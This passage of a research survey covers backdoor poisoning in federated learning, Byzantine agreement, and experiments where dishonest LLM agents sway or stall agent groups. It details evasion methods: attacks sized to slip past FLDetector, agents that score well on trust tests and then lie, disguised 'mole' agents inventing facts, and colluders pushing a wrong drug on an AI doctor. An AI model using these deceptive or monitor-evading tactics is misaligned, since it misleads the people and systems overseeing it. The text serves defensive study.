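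Robust Learning Rate reverses the change to a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. It was the only rule that reduced IBA's success on both datasets. But when Dao and colleagues trained a model from scratch with this rule and no attackers, its accuracy was 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

Several robust rules appear to perform worse than no defence, but the server's learning rate may explain part of the difference. Dao and colleagues set this rate to 0.1 for the methods that use it, and found that a low rate slows both the planting and the removal of a backdoor. After the attack, the fixed patch's success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under plain averaging, 20 under the trimmed mean and six under the median. If the trimmed mean and the median changed the model more in each round, the backdoor would be both planted and removed faster under those rules.

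When each attacker instead sent one heavily enlarged update, clipping reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to zero and the trimmed mean reduced it to 0.8%, but Krum left it at 75.8%. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates lie far from the honest ones but close to one another, and Krum selects updates with near neighbours.

This can happen only if the round contains more colluders than Krum was set to tolerate. With ten updates and a tolerance of three attackers, Krum sums each update's distances to its five nearest neighbours. A distant group therefore needs at least six members before one of them has five neighbours nearby. In a smaller group, each member's sum would include large distances to honest updates. On handwriting, the same attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time against Krum, so the failure is not general.

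**Detectors.** BackFed also measured the share of malicious updates that different detectors caught. These figures are for the fixed patch.

| Detector | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83% | 26% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 67% | 43% |
| FLDetector | 20% | 21% |
| FLAME | 12% | 69% |
| DeepSight | 10% | 94% |

The best detector on photographs was among the worst on handwriting, and the reverse was true of DeepSight. Dao and colleagues call Multi-Krum the best detector, but they gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know.

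BackdoorIndicator's catch rate is also misleading. In this simulation, rounds with at least one attacker had an average of about 1.5 attackers among the ten clients, so a detector that flagged every client would be correct in about 15% of its flags. BackdoorIndicator was correct in 11% to 14% of its flags, depending on the attack. In rounds with no attackers, it flagged 99% of honest updates. Li and colleagues saw far fewer false alarms, and part of the difference may come from the choice of unrelated images. In one of their tests, BackdoorIndicator flagged 14% of honest updates when the server used other photographs and 57% when it used random noise.

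Multi-Krum removed 82% of the IBA attack's malicious updates on CIFAR-10, but the trigger still worked every time. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers could reach a 60% success rate on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning began. Much of these triggers' effect comes from weaknesses already present in the unpoisoned model, which no rule for combining updates can filter out.

### The FLPoison benchmark

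Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. They also varied the dataset, the training method and how unevenly the data were spread across clients, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Unlike in BackFed, every client took part in every round. Seven of the attacks poisoned data to cause errors the attacker chose, mostly through backdoors. The table shows the average success rates of these seven attacks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

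| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Clipping | 76% |
| Trimmed mean | 69% |
| FoolsGold | 48% |
| Median | 42% |
| DeepSight | 36% |
| Krum | 29% |
| FLAME | 22% |
| FLTrust | 19% |

These averages combine strong and weak attacks, so a defence with a low average may still fail against a particular attack. The simplest backdoor, a fixed patch that every attacker used in full, had the highest average success rate across the defences, 73% on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10. The more complicated attacks needed tuning for each task, and some failed without it. FLPoison did not include A3FL or IBA, the attacks that did best in BackFed.

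### Recurring flaws in 50 papers

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences and identified six common flaws in their tests.

| Flaw | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Relying on MNIST, which is hard to attack even without a defence | about 30% |
| Spreading data evenly among clients | about 50% |
| Using a slow training method, which gives attackers more time | about 40% |
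| Not testing a large federation of devices | 76% |
| Using only simple attacks | about 40% |
| Not reporting results for individual clients | 96% |

The re-tests covered three defences, with up to 20% of clients malicious. The attacks were sabotage, not backdoors, so the accuracy losses are weak evidence of whether a trigger would work. The tests do show how much the choice of conditions can affect a defence's apparent strength.

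With the trimmed mean and FedAvg, sabotage reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST. Losses were much greater on other datasets, reaching about 50% on CIFAR-10. Uneven data also made attacks more damaging. On pictures of clothing, accuracy under one attack fell from 80% to 59% as the researchers made the data less even, and a stronger attack reduced it to 51%.

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its history and removes clients whose actual updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. It worked perfectly on slightly altered versions of MNIST and the clothing pictures, but missed every attacker on handwriting from real writers, where honest updates varied so much that malicious ones didn't stand out.

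Khan and colleagues also designed an attack on FLDetector. The attacker calculates the same prediction as the server and adds a harmful change about as large as the usual prediction error. In 12 of 24 tests on MNIST, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, FLDetector missed every attacker. It often removed honest clients instead, and in one test it removed 62% of them. A backdoor attacker could use the same method, because a harmful change of this size blends in with the usual error whatever its purpose.

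The third defence, FedRecover, is designed to reconstruct a clean model after the server has identified the attackers. It estimates what honest clients would have sent, so that they do not have to repeat all their training. On CIFAR-10, the recovered model was 19 percentage points less accurate than one that had never been attacked. In another test, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch without the attackers reached about 80% for the same amount of client work.

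The scale of a test can also make a defence look more necessary than it is. In a simulation with about 300,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, sabotage had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. This agrees with an earlier finding by Shejwalkar, who also co-wrote this study, that large federations withstand sabotage well.

### Why the results disagree

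FLAME was among the best defences in FLPoison, but in BackFed the fixed patch worked 84% of the time with FLAME and 58% without it. Li and colleagues kept the attack the same and varied how unevenly the data were spread among participants. Their results suggest that this unevenness could explain the difference. The table gives the share of a lone attacker's updates that FLAME caught in their tests.

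| Dataset | Mildly uneven data | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97% | 5% |
| Handwriting | 100% | 9% |

When clients' data are similar, honest updates form a tight group and the attacker's update falls outside it. As the data become less alike, some honest updates lie further from the group than the malicious one. The server may then reject them and keep the attacker's, which then makes up a larger share of the average than it would without a defence. This probably explains how FLAME made the attack in BackFed stronger.

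Test results also depend on the attack schedule. Papers that propose a defence often test it against one enlarged update, which clipping or trimming can easily stop. BackFed's main tests used many ordinary-sized updates over 300 rounds. The number of attackers per round is constant when every client participates in every round, but in these tests it varied by chance and could exceed the number an aggregation rule was set to tolerate.

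The choice of trigger makes an even larger difference. Against Krum in BackFed, the fixed patch succeeded 5% of the time and IBA, an optimised trigger, succeeded every time under otherwise identical conditions. A paper could therefore report that Krum almost eliminates backdoors or that it does nothing to stop them, depending on whether it tested only fixed patches or only optimised triggers.

Some of the disagreement comes from faulty code. Dao and colleagues found that most published attacks add the trigger after the software has rescaled the image, although a real attacker can only change the original image. A3FL's code also allowed altered images to have impossible pixel values, and correcting this made the attack significantly weaker. Neurotoxin used the same poisoned data for training and testing. Such errors make attacks look stronger, and 3DFed's faulty copy of the defence DeepSight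 made DeepSight look weaker.

### What each defence costs

Dao and colleagues measured how much harm defences did when there was no attack. The last column gives the share of honest updates that each detector rejected.

| Defence | Accuracy | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | – |
| FLDetector | 74.1% | 5% |
| DeepSight | 73.7% | 26% |
| Clipping | 73.3% | – |
| FLAME | 72.6% | 39% |
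| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | – |
| Krum | 68.2% | – |
| BackdoorIndicator | 61.3% | 99% |
| Median | 54.1% | – |
| FoolsGold | 10.2% | – |

FoolsGold's results may depend on how it is set up. In CIFAR-10 tests by Li and colleagues, the model stayed more than 90% accurate with FoolsGold. In FLPoison, however, average accuracy on MNIST under data-poisoning attacks was 50% with FoolsGold and 90% without a defence.

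Average accuracy can also hide harm to some clients. FLAME rejected 39% of honest updates and lost only about two percentage points of accuracy, probably because the remaining clients had similar data. Li and colleagues found that detectors tend to misjudge honest clients whose updates are large and variable, who often have large or lopsided datasets. The shared model may then serve those clients badly, as with the unusual hospital mentioned earlier.

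The defences also differ in the data, storage and computing time they need. FLTrust requires clean data that resemble the clients' own. BackdoorIndicator and Coward can use unrelated images, but the server has to train the model on them every round. FoolsGold and FLDetector need a record of each client's past updates. FedRecover stores every update, which took Khan and colleagues about 200 gigabytes for 100 clients training a small digit recogniser. The rules in BackFed all took less than 0.6 seconds per round to compute. But FoolsGold and FLAME compare every pair of clients, so a round with 5,000 phones would need about 12.5 million comparisons.

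Ordinary secure aggregation rules out nearly all these defences, along with Krum and the median. A federation of banks might agree to give up secure aggregation, or to let the server inspect updates inside secure hardware. A phone company that has promised its users secure aggregation has fewer choices. It could use clipping with proofs of length, or FLIP, in which honest phones do the repair themselves.

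## What agreement theory promises, and whether LLM agents meet it

In federated learning, one server combines the updates and sends every client the same result. A group of LLM agents may have no central server, in which case its honest members must agree on an answer by exchanging messages, some of which may be lies. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the best-known account of how many liars a group can withstand.

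### The Byzantine generals

Several divisions of an army surround a city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger and must all attack or all retreat, but some of them may be traitors. The problem reduces to one general, the commander, sending an order to the others, his lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they follow the order he sent.

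If messages are unsigned, this is possible only when more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. A group with m traitors therefore needs at least 3m + 1 members, or four for one traitor and seven for two.

Three generals cannot cope with one traitor because a loyal lieutenant cannot tell who is lying. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that his own order was to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

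- Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and invented the order to retreat. The commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.
- The commander is the traitor and gave the two lieutenants different orders.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives an order to retreat has to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things if the commander is the traitor. The argument extends to larger groups, because if 3m generals could cope with m traitors, three generals could cope with one by each simulating m generals.

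Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about. If one lieutenant reports a loyal commander's order to attack as an order to retreat, the other two still each count two orders to attack and one to retreat. If a disloyal commander orders two lieutenants to attack and the third to retreat, all three count two to one for attacking. Tolerating more traitors takes more rounds of relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly. Four generals with one traitor need nine messages, and seven with two traitors need 156.

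A simple majority of loyal generals isn't enough, because a traitor can tell different generals different things. Signatures that nobody can forge remove this advantage. Lieutenant 2 could not invent a signed order, and the lieutenants could expose a commander who had signed two different orders. Lamport and colleagues show that signatures make the problem solvable for any number of traitors.

Software that connects LLM agents can have a similar effect if it posts every message where all the agents can read it, so that the honest agents have the same list of proposals. If they all applied the same fixed rule to it, such as taking the median, they would agree however many attackers there were, although the attackers could still influence the answer.

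### Whether LLM agents reach agreement

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested agreement with a game in which no answer was better than another. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents publicly posted a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

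The agents often failed even without attackers. Only 41.6% of 600 runs with groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents succeeded. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of 16 in only 33.3%. Mentioning possible attackers in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and roughly doubled the time the agents took to agree.

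The researchers then added one to four attackers to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each combination 25 times. Even one attacker sharply reduced the success rate. In most failures, the group ran out of time before reaching agreement. Invalid results were rare.

This doesn't show that imposing an answer is difficult, because the prompts told the attackers to prevent agreement and gave them no answer to promote. The attackers could also vote on whether to stop. With four attackers in a group of 12, the honest agents could end the game only if all eight voted to stop.

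In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. Some attackers pushed for high numbers and others for low ones to split the honest agents. A run succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number at the end. With 15 honest agents, the Byzantine bound allows up to seven attackers, but the groups often failed with far fewer. The table shows success rates at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

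| Temperature | No attackers | 2 attackers | 4 attackers | 4 attackers, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, so small differences mean little. With six attackers, no run succeeded, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

These failures are consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists. In both games, every agent could read the same proposals, so the honest agents could have agreed by all adopting the median. They had instructions to follow the bulk of the proposals but no exact rule for doing so. The experiments therefore show that small models are poor at coordinating on a rule of their own.

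The filter in the last column handles much of this for the honest agents. Before an honest agent sees the proposals, software trims them as the trimmed mean does, removing as many from each end as there are attackers. The filter also worked in every run when it removed six from each end and there were only zero, two or four attackers. With no attackers, that leaves three of the 15 numbers, so the agents have little to disagree about.

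The attackers were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that attackers who stayed within the honest range could evade it, as colluding clients can evade the trimmed mean. They also count agreement on any number as a success, even if the attackers imposed it. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts this kind of filter to agents that exchange arguments.

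### Agreement on a wrong answer

Agents can agree and still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not define what makes a plan bad. They suggested a majority vote and argued that traitors can change its result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan is clearly bad.

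That argument fails for questions with a right answer. Suppose two of seven agents are colluders, which is within the Byzantine bound, and two of the five honest agents mistakenly choose the wrong answer that the colluders support. The wrong answer wins four to three, and a perfect agreement protocol would then make every honest agent adopt it.

The Condorcet jury theorem states conditions under which a majority vote becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching 100%. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out, the theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are more likely to be right than wrong, and vote independently.

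Suppose each honest voter is right with probability 0.7. The probability that at least three of five are right is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%. If two of the five collude on the wrong answer, all three honest voters have to be right, which has probability 0.7³, or about 34%.

| Honest voters | Dishonest voters | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 84% |
| 4 | 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 2 | 34% |
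| 13 | 2 | 83% |

Two colluders turn a group that is usually right into one that is usually wrong, even though honest voters are still the majority. It takes ten more honest voters to offset their effect.

### When honest agents make the same mistakes

Copies of one model don't vote independently. In the extreme case, they always give the same answer, so five honest copies are right 70% of the time, no more often than one. Three such copies facing two colluders are also right 70% of the time, compared with 34% for three independent voters, because the copies never split their vote. But thirteen identical copies facing two colluders are still right only 70% of the time, compared with 83% for independent voters, and adding more copies doesn't help.

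Most groups fall between these extremes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies. If n voters have a correlation of c, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) · c)

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

Correlation limits a large group's accuracy when some questions mislead most of its members. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Each is right 70% of the time overall, but a very large group would get nearly all the misleading questions wrong, so its accuracy could not rise above 80%. Colluders wouldn't need to act on those questions, and on the others they could support the wrong answer the honest model gives most often.

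Real models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Using models from different companies may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers if they shared a developer or architecture, and also if they were more accurate.

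### How one stubborn agent moves the others

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe how a dishonest agent sways the others in a debate. They use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which comes from research on how people change their opinions. Let bᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i gives to an answer in round t, and sᵢ the probability it gave before the discussion. In the next round,

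bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ · sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) · [αᵢ · bᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · bⱼ(t)]

γᵢ is the agent's stubbornness, or how strongly its original belief keeps pulling on it. αᵢ is the weight of its current belief relative to other agents' beliefs. wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that goes to agent j, and these shares add up to 1.

Suppose an attacker always assigns probability 1 to a wrong answer, and the honest agents start at 0. If the honest agents have no stubbornness (γ = 0), all of them eventually reach 1, however little attention they give the attacker. Their attention only affects how long this takes. In a group of six where everyone hears everyone equally and α = 0.5, the honest agents move a tenth of the remaining distance each round and are 65% of the way to 1 after ten rounds.

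With some stubbornness, the honest agents stop short of the attacker's belief. Their openness to others is

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα)

If everyone hears everyone and each honest agent gives the attacker a share w of its attention, the honest agents settle at

ψw / (1 − ψ(1 − w))

With γ = 0.2, α = 0.5 and w = 0.2, this is 0.29. The analysis covers only one attacker, but by the same equation, two colluders among the six would get 40% of each honest agent's attention and raise that agent's final belief to 0.44.

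The attacker's position also matters. In a star network, one agent, the hub, exchanges messages with all the others, and they hear only from the hub. If the attacker is the hub, the honest agents settle at ψ, which is 0.67 here. If the attacker is an outer agent, the honest agents' average is only 0.15.

Abedini and colleagues compared the equation with real discussions of 200 multiple-choice questions. They used six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, in groups of four to eight agents. One agent in each group had instructions to defend a wrong answer. In each of ten rounds, every agent reported a probability for each option.

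The fitted equation explained 85% to 98% of the variation in these reports, depending on the model and the type of question. When it was fitted only up to round 7, its predictions for the last three rounds explained 77% to 97%. This test may be easy, because beliefs often settle within ten rounds and a forecast of no further change might also do well.

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had less success with the simpler DeGroot model, which leaves out stubbornness. Disagreement among their agents shrank exponentially, but the model did not predict the opinion they settled on. That opinion depended strongly on the topic and the language models' biases, and hardly at all on the agents' initial opinions. The Friedkin-Johnsen equation can account for this only if s represents a model's underlying bias and not just its first answer.

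The attacks had the effects the equation predicts. Abedini and colleagues selected questions that all the honest agents ended up answering correctly without an attacker, then measured the share of honest agents that switched from the right answer to a wrong one when an attacker was present. In groups of six, this share was 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% when all agents heard each other, and 24% with the attacker on the outside. Any wrong answer counted, so these figures may include agents that were merely confused.

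### A defence that adapts trust

According to the equation, a group can resist an attacker by adding honest agents, making them more stubborn or giving the attacker less attention. Adding agents costs money, and stubborn agents find it harder to agree. Abedini and colleagues therefore designed a defence that adjusts attention. The system's owner tests each agent on questions with known answers and gives it a trust score. The agents see these scores next to each other's messages, with instructions to follow the most trusted agents instead of a simple majority.

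In the warm-up version, the owner first asks ten test questions and sets each agent's score to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right scores 0.64. These scores then stay fixed. In the random-checks version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of later questions. A third version combines the two.

The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and gave wrong answers afterwards. The table shows attack success rates.

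| Model | No defence | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Both, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Against an adaptive attacker, the warm-up version was much worse than no defence, because it told honest agents to follow an attacker that had earned a high score. Random checks reduced much of this harm, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. Random checks alone also increased attack success for MiniMax, although the paper says the defence helped every model.

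Abedini and colleagues call the adaptive attacker a worst case because it knows which questions belong to the warm-up. But an attacker could also avoid detection by lying rarely. If it answered only one question in 20 wrongly, its accuracy would be 95% and its warm-up score about 0.90. The defence also needs a central owner with questions whose answers are known, which an open network of agents from different companies might not have.

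### Consensus sampling

Models that never read one another's messages can't persuade one another. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes consensus sampling, a method that returns only outputs that several models could plausibly have produced. The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, but doesn't know which.

1. The algorithm picks a model at random and has it generate an output.
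2. It calculates how likely each of the k models was to generate that output.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest likelihoods divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects the output, it tries again. After R failed attempts, it returns no answer.

Suppose k = 3 and s = 2. If an output has likelihoods of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 under the three models, the algorithm accepts it 95% of the time. If an output has a likelihood of 0.5 under a backdoored model and 0.00001 under each of the other two, the algorithm accepts it about one time in 17,000.

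The algorithm guarantees that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If those models produce a hidden security flaw once in a million answers and R is 10, the chance that the algorithm returns one is at most 1 in 100,000, whatever the other models do. This holds for every prompt and any definition of "unsafe". To get a backdoor through, colluders must therefore plant it in more than k − s models, or at least two of the three in this example.

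The risk guarantee doesn't require a safe majority, but without one the dishonest models can block agreement every time by giving every honest output a likelihood of zero, so the algorithm returns no answer. Even a safe majority can fail to produce an answer if its members rarely give similar likelihoods to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues measure this overlap from 0 to 1. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm returns no answer at most 35% of the time if R is 10, and at most 0.5% if R is 50. Raising R to 50 also increases the limit on hidden flaws to one in 20,000 answers.

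Overlap is high for yes-or-no questions if the models usually agree, but it can be close to zero for long texts because two models almost never word them the same way. An experiment with 30 image prompts avoided this problem because both honest sources were the same model. The third source hid a credit card number in its images. Consensus sampling never returned any of those images, and with R = 4 it always returned an answer. Copies of one model overlap as much as possible, but a backdoor in the original would be in all of them.

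## Experiments that manipulate groups of LLM agents

Honest agents can talk one another into errors, so an experiment with a dishonest agent needs a control group of only honest agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports such errors in groups of copies of one model. Suppose a group answers 80 of 100 questions correctly by silent vote, 74 after an honest discussion, and 60 after a discussion that includes an attacker. Discussion itself then accounts for six of the lost answers, and the attacker accounts for the other 14. Researchers who compared the attacked group only with the silent vote would wrongly attribute all 20 to the attacker.

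### One dishonest agent in a discussion

The earliest experiments used a single attacker. In 2024, Amayuelas, Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker could derail a group's debate with arguments written by a language model, as *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts. A 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* found that neither adding honest agents nor extending the discussion reliably helps against such attacks.

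Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, tested attackers that tried to look cooperative. Teams of GPT-4o mini agents answered 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, arithmetic, school maths, biographies and programming. One agent, in a randomly chosen position, had secret instructions to do one of four things:

- argue for an answer that was defensible but inferior
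- steer the team towards a slightly different question
- present invented facts as common knowledge
- waste time on unnecessary detail

The researchers organised the teams in three ways. In the first, all agents were peers and voted at the end. In the second, a coordinator handed out the work and collected the results. In the third, agents at the top planned the work, and those below carried it out and checked it. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks.

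| Attack | Peers | Coordinator | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 71% | 76% |
| Inferior answer | 67% | 62% | 67% |
| Different question | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Invented facts | 57% | 61% | 64% |
| Wasted time | 75% | 71% | 75% |

Invented facts did the most damage in groups of peers, where no agent was in charge of checking them. Programming accuracy in these groups fell from 84% to 55% when the attacker invented facts, such as by recommending a software library that didn't exist, and to 51% when it changed the question. Teams with a coordinator lost the least accuracy on average, probably because the coordinator does most of the planning and other agents have little influence over it. An attacker acting as the coordinator could presumably do much more harm.

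In Xie and colleagues' experiments, an attacker that changed the question reduced the layered teams' accuracy on school maths from 94% to 69%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of teams with a coordinator only from 93% to 87%. These results don't support the paper's description of the layered teams as highly robust on tasks including school maths.

The time-waster hardly affected accuracy but made the work more expensive, because providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Teams of peers used 56% more tokens with a time-waster among them, layered teams 49% more, and teams with a coordinator 25% more. An operator who monitored only the quality of the answers would miss this attack.

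A further test varied the number of agents in a team of peers working on programming questions, while an attacker tried to change the question. Accuracy was 56% with three agents and 31% with six. It also fell as the number of discussion rounds rose from one to four. The opinion model in the previous section predicts the opposite effect for team size, because in that model each extra honest agent reduces the attention that agents give the attacker.

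Honest agents may have adopted and repeated the changed question, making it seem to have more independent support in larger teams. Larger teams of GPT-4o mini might also be worse at programming even when every agent is honest. Separating these explanations requires measuring the accuracy of honest teams at each size, a control that experiments on discussion also need.

Xie and colleagues also built a detector, AgentXposed, which looks for agents whose behaviour changes during the task. A language model scores each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, one of which combines honesty and humility. If an agent's scores move by more than one point on average, the detector asks it a series of questions, each depending on the previous reply, as in a police interview.

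In discussions of general-knowledge questions, the detector caught 56% to 78% of the hidden attackers, depending on the attack and the type of team. Between 75% and 84% of the agents it accused were attackers. It was best at catching agents that argued for an inferior answer and worst at catching agents that wasted time, which behave much like thorough agents. It caught up to 95% of attackers that made no effort to hide, so it misses attackers largely because they disguise themselves.

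### An insider who blocks agreement

Sun and colleagues studied an insider whose only aim was to stop honest agents from agreeing, unlike the attackers above, who tried to make a team's work worse. Three honest GPT-4o agents and one attacker each started at a random whole number from 0 to 20. In every round, each agent sent a short message and chose a new number. The honest agents succeeded if all three reached the same number, whatever it was, within ten rounds. The experiment therefore tests whether an attacker can block agreement, not whether it can impose a particular answer.

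The researchers gave each honest agent one of three personalities. Stubborn agents preferred to stay near their current number, suggestible agents preferred to move towards someone else's, and neutral agents balanced the two. Three agents can have ten possible combinations of personalities, and the researchers ran each combination 50 times with each kind of attacker. In the control runs, an extra neutral agent replaced the attacker.

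One attacker was a GPT-4o agent instructed to prevent agreement while appearing helpful. The other was a small neural network. To train it, the researchers first recorded 1,000 games in which the attacker chose numbers at random, and used them to build a simulator of how honest agents respond. The simulator predicted an agent's next number exactly in only 53% to 62% of cases, but its errors were usually small. The researchers then trained the network on the simulator for five million steps, with a penalty whenever the honest agents agreed. The network chose only its number, and a fixed template supplied the message.

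The table shows how often the honest agents agreed.

| Honest agents | No attacker | Prompted attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten combinations | 95% | 86% | 83% |
| Three suggestible | 96% | 72% | 82% |
| Two stubborn, one suggestible | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| One of each | 96% | 98% | 82% |
| Two stubborn, one neutral | 82% | 92% | 96% |

The fall from 95% to 86% is far too large to be chance over 500 runs. The evidence that the two attackers differ is much weaker. The honest agents agreed in 430 of 500 runs with the prompted attacker and 417 of 500 with the trained one. If the two attackers were equally effective, a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. Each attacker was also stronger in five of the ten combinations, so the results only tentatively support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that training makes a better attacker.

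In the last row of the table, agents agreed more often with an attacker than without one. The attacker's number might have given the two stubborn agents and the neutral one a common point to move towards. The result could also be partly chance, because it comes from 50 runs per attacker and is the most striking of ten comparisons.

The trained attacker needed to know the honest agents' personalities, but a classifier identified all of them from a single game. An attacker that relied on this classifier limited agreement to 84%. These personalities came from strongly worded instructions, however, and agents without such instructions would probably be harder to tell apart.

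Even with the trained attacker, the honest agents reached agreement in five games out of six. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz and colleagues found a much sharper drop in agreement with one attacker, but their honest agents had to vote to end the game. In this experiment, the game ended as soon as the three honest agents held the same number, so the attacker could not withhold a vote or make them disagree again.

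### Four assistants against one doctor

Several colluders can make a false claim look like independent agreement, unlike a lone attacker who repeats it. *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) tested this with an "AI doctor" that had to choose a medicine after hearing from assistants, which all pushed the same wrong treatment and cited vague safety concerns and new protocols. In one example, the assistants recommended hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for high blood pressure instead of the standard drug lisinopril.

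The researchers compared three versions of the doctor: a fixed rule that accepted any answer on which more than three assistants agreed, a language model instructed to respect the majority, and a language model without that instruction. The main test used 50 questions about common illnesses, four colluding assistants and the model Llama 3.3 70B.

| Doctor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 100% |
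| Told to respect the majority | 98% |
| Not told to | 98% |

The result for the fixed rule follows from its definition, since four assistants are more than three. The other two results suggest that telling the doctor to follow the majority makes no difference. The doctors with and without that instruction differed only in a smaller test on a single question, which the researchers ran with both Llama and Grok 4 Fast. In that test, four or six colluders misled every version of the doctor. Two colluders failed against the fixed rule and the doctor told to follow the majority, but the doctor with no instructions still gave a wrong prescription.

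Telling a doctor to follow the majority is unlikely to make it harder to mislead, so the result is better explained by how the researchers measured success. They counted any difference from the reference answer, even in dose or frequency, as a successful attack. If the reference answer was lisinopril 10 mg once a day, a doctor that ignored the assistants and prescribed 20 mg still counted as misled. Bashir and colleagues note that the doctor with no instructions often named the right drug with the wrong dose. Such errors can harm a patient, but they aren't what the colluders asked for.

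The 98% figure therefore doesn't measure how often colluders imposed their answer. The study reports no results for a doctor working without colluders, so some of the dosing errors might have occurred anyway. A stricter measure would count only prescriptions for the drug the assistants recommended. In the hydroxyzine example, the doctor did adopt their drug, and explained that agreement among several consultants pointed to a change in practice. This example shows that colluders can impose an answer, but not how often they do.

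Bashir and colleagues also conclude that coordinated assistants are more dangerous than uncoordinated ones. However, they report no test in which each assistant pushed a different wrong drug, which would be needed to support this conclusion. The single-question test varied the number of assistants, but the assistants always agreed with one another.

Finally, the researchers added a verifier that compared the doctor's prescription with the reference answer and corrected any errors. This reduced the attack's success rate to zero. The verifier could hardly have failed, because it held the same answers that the researchers used for grading. A real verifier would have to find the right guideline for each patient and interpret it correctly.

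### Colluders who both have to act

Colluding agents with access to tools can also do harm directly. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests for teams of four agents with different jobs in news, education, finance, healthcare or law. A legal team, for example, has one agent each for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. The tools were simulated, and some represented harmful actions, such as boosting articles that provoke outrage.

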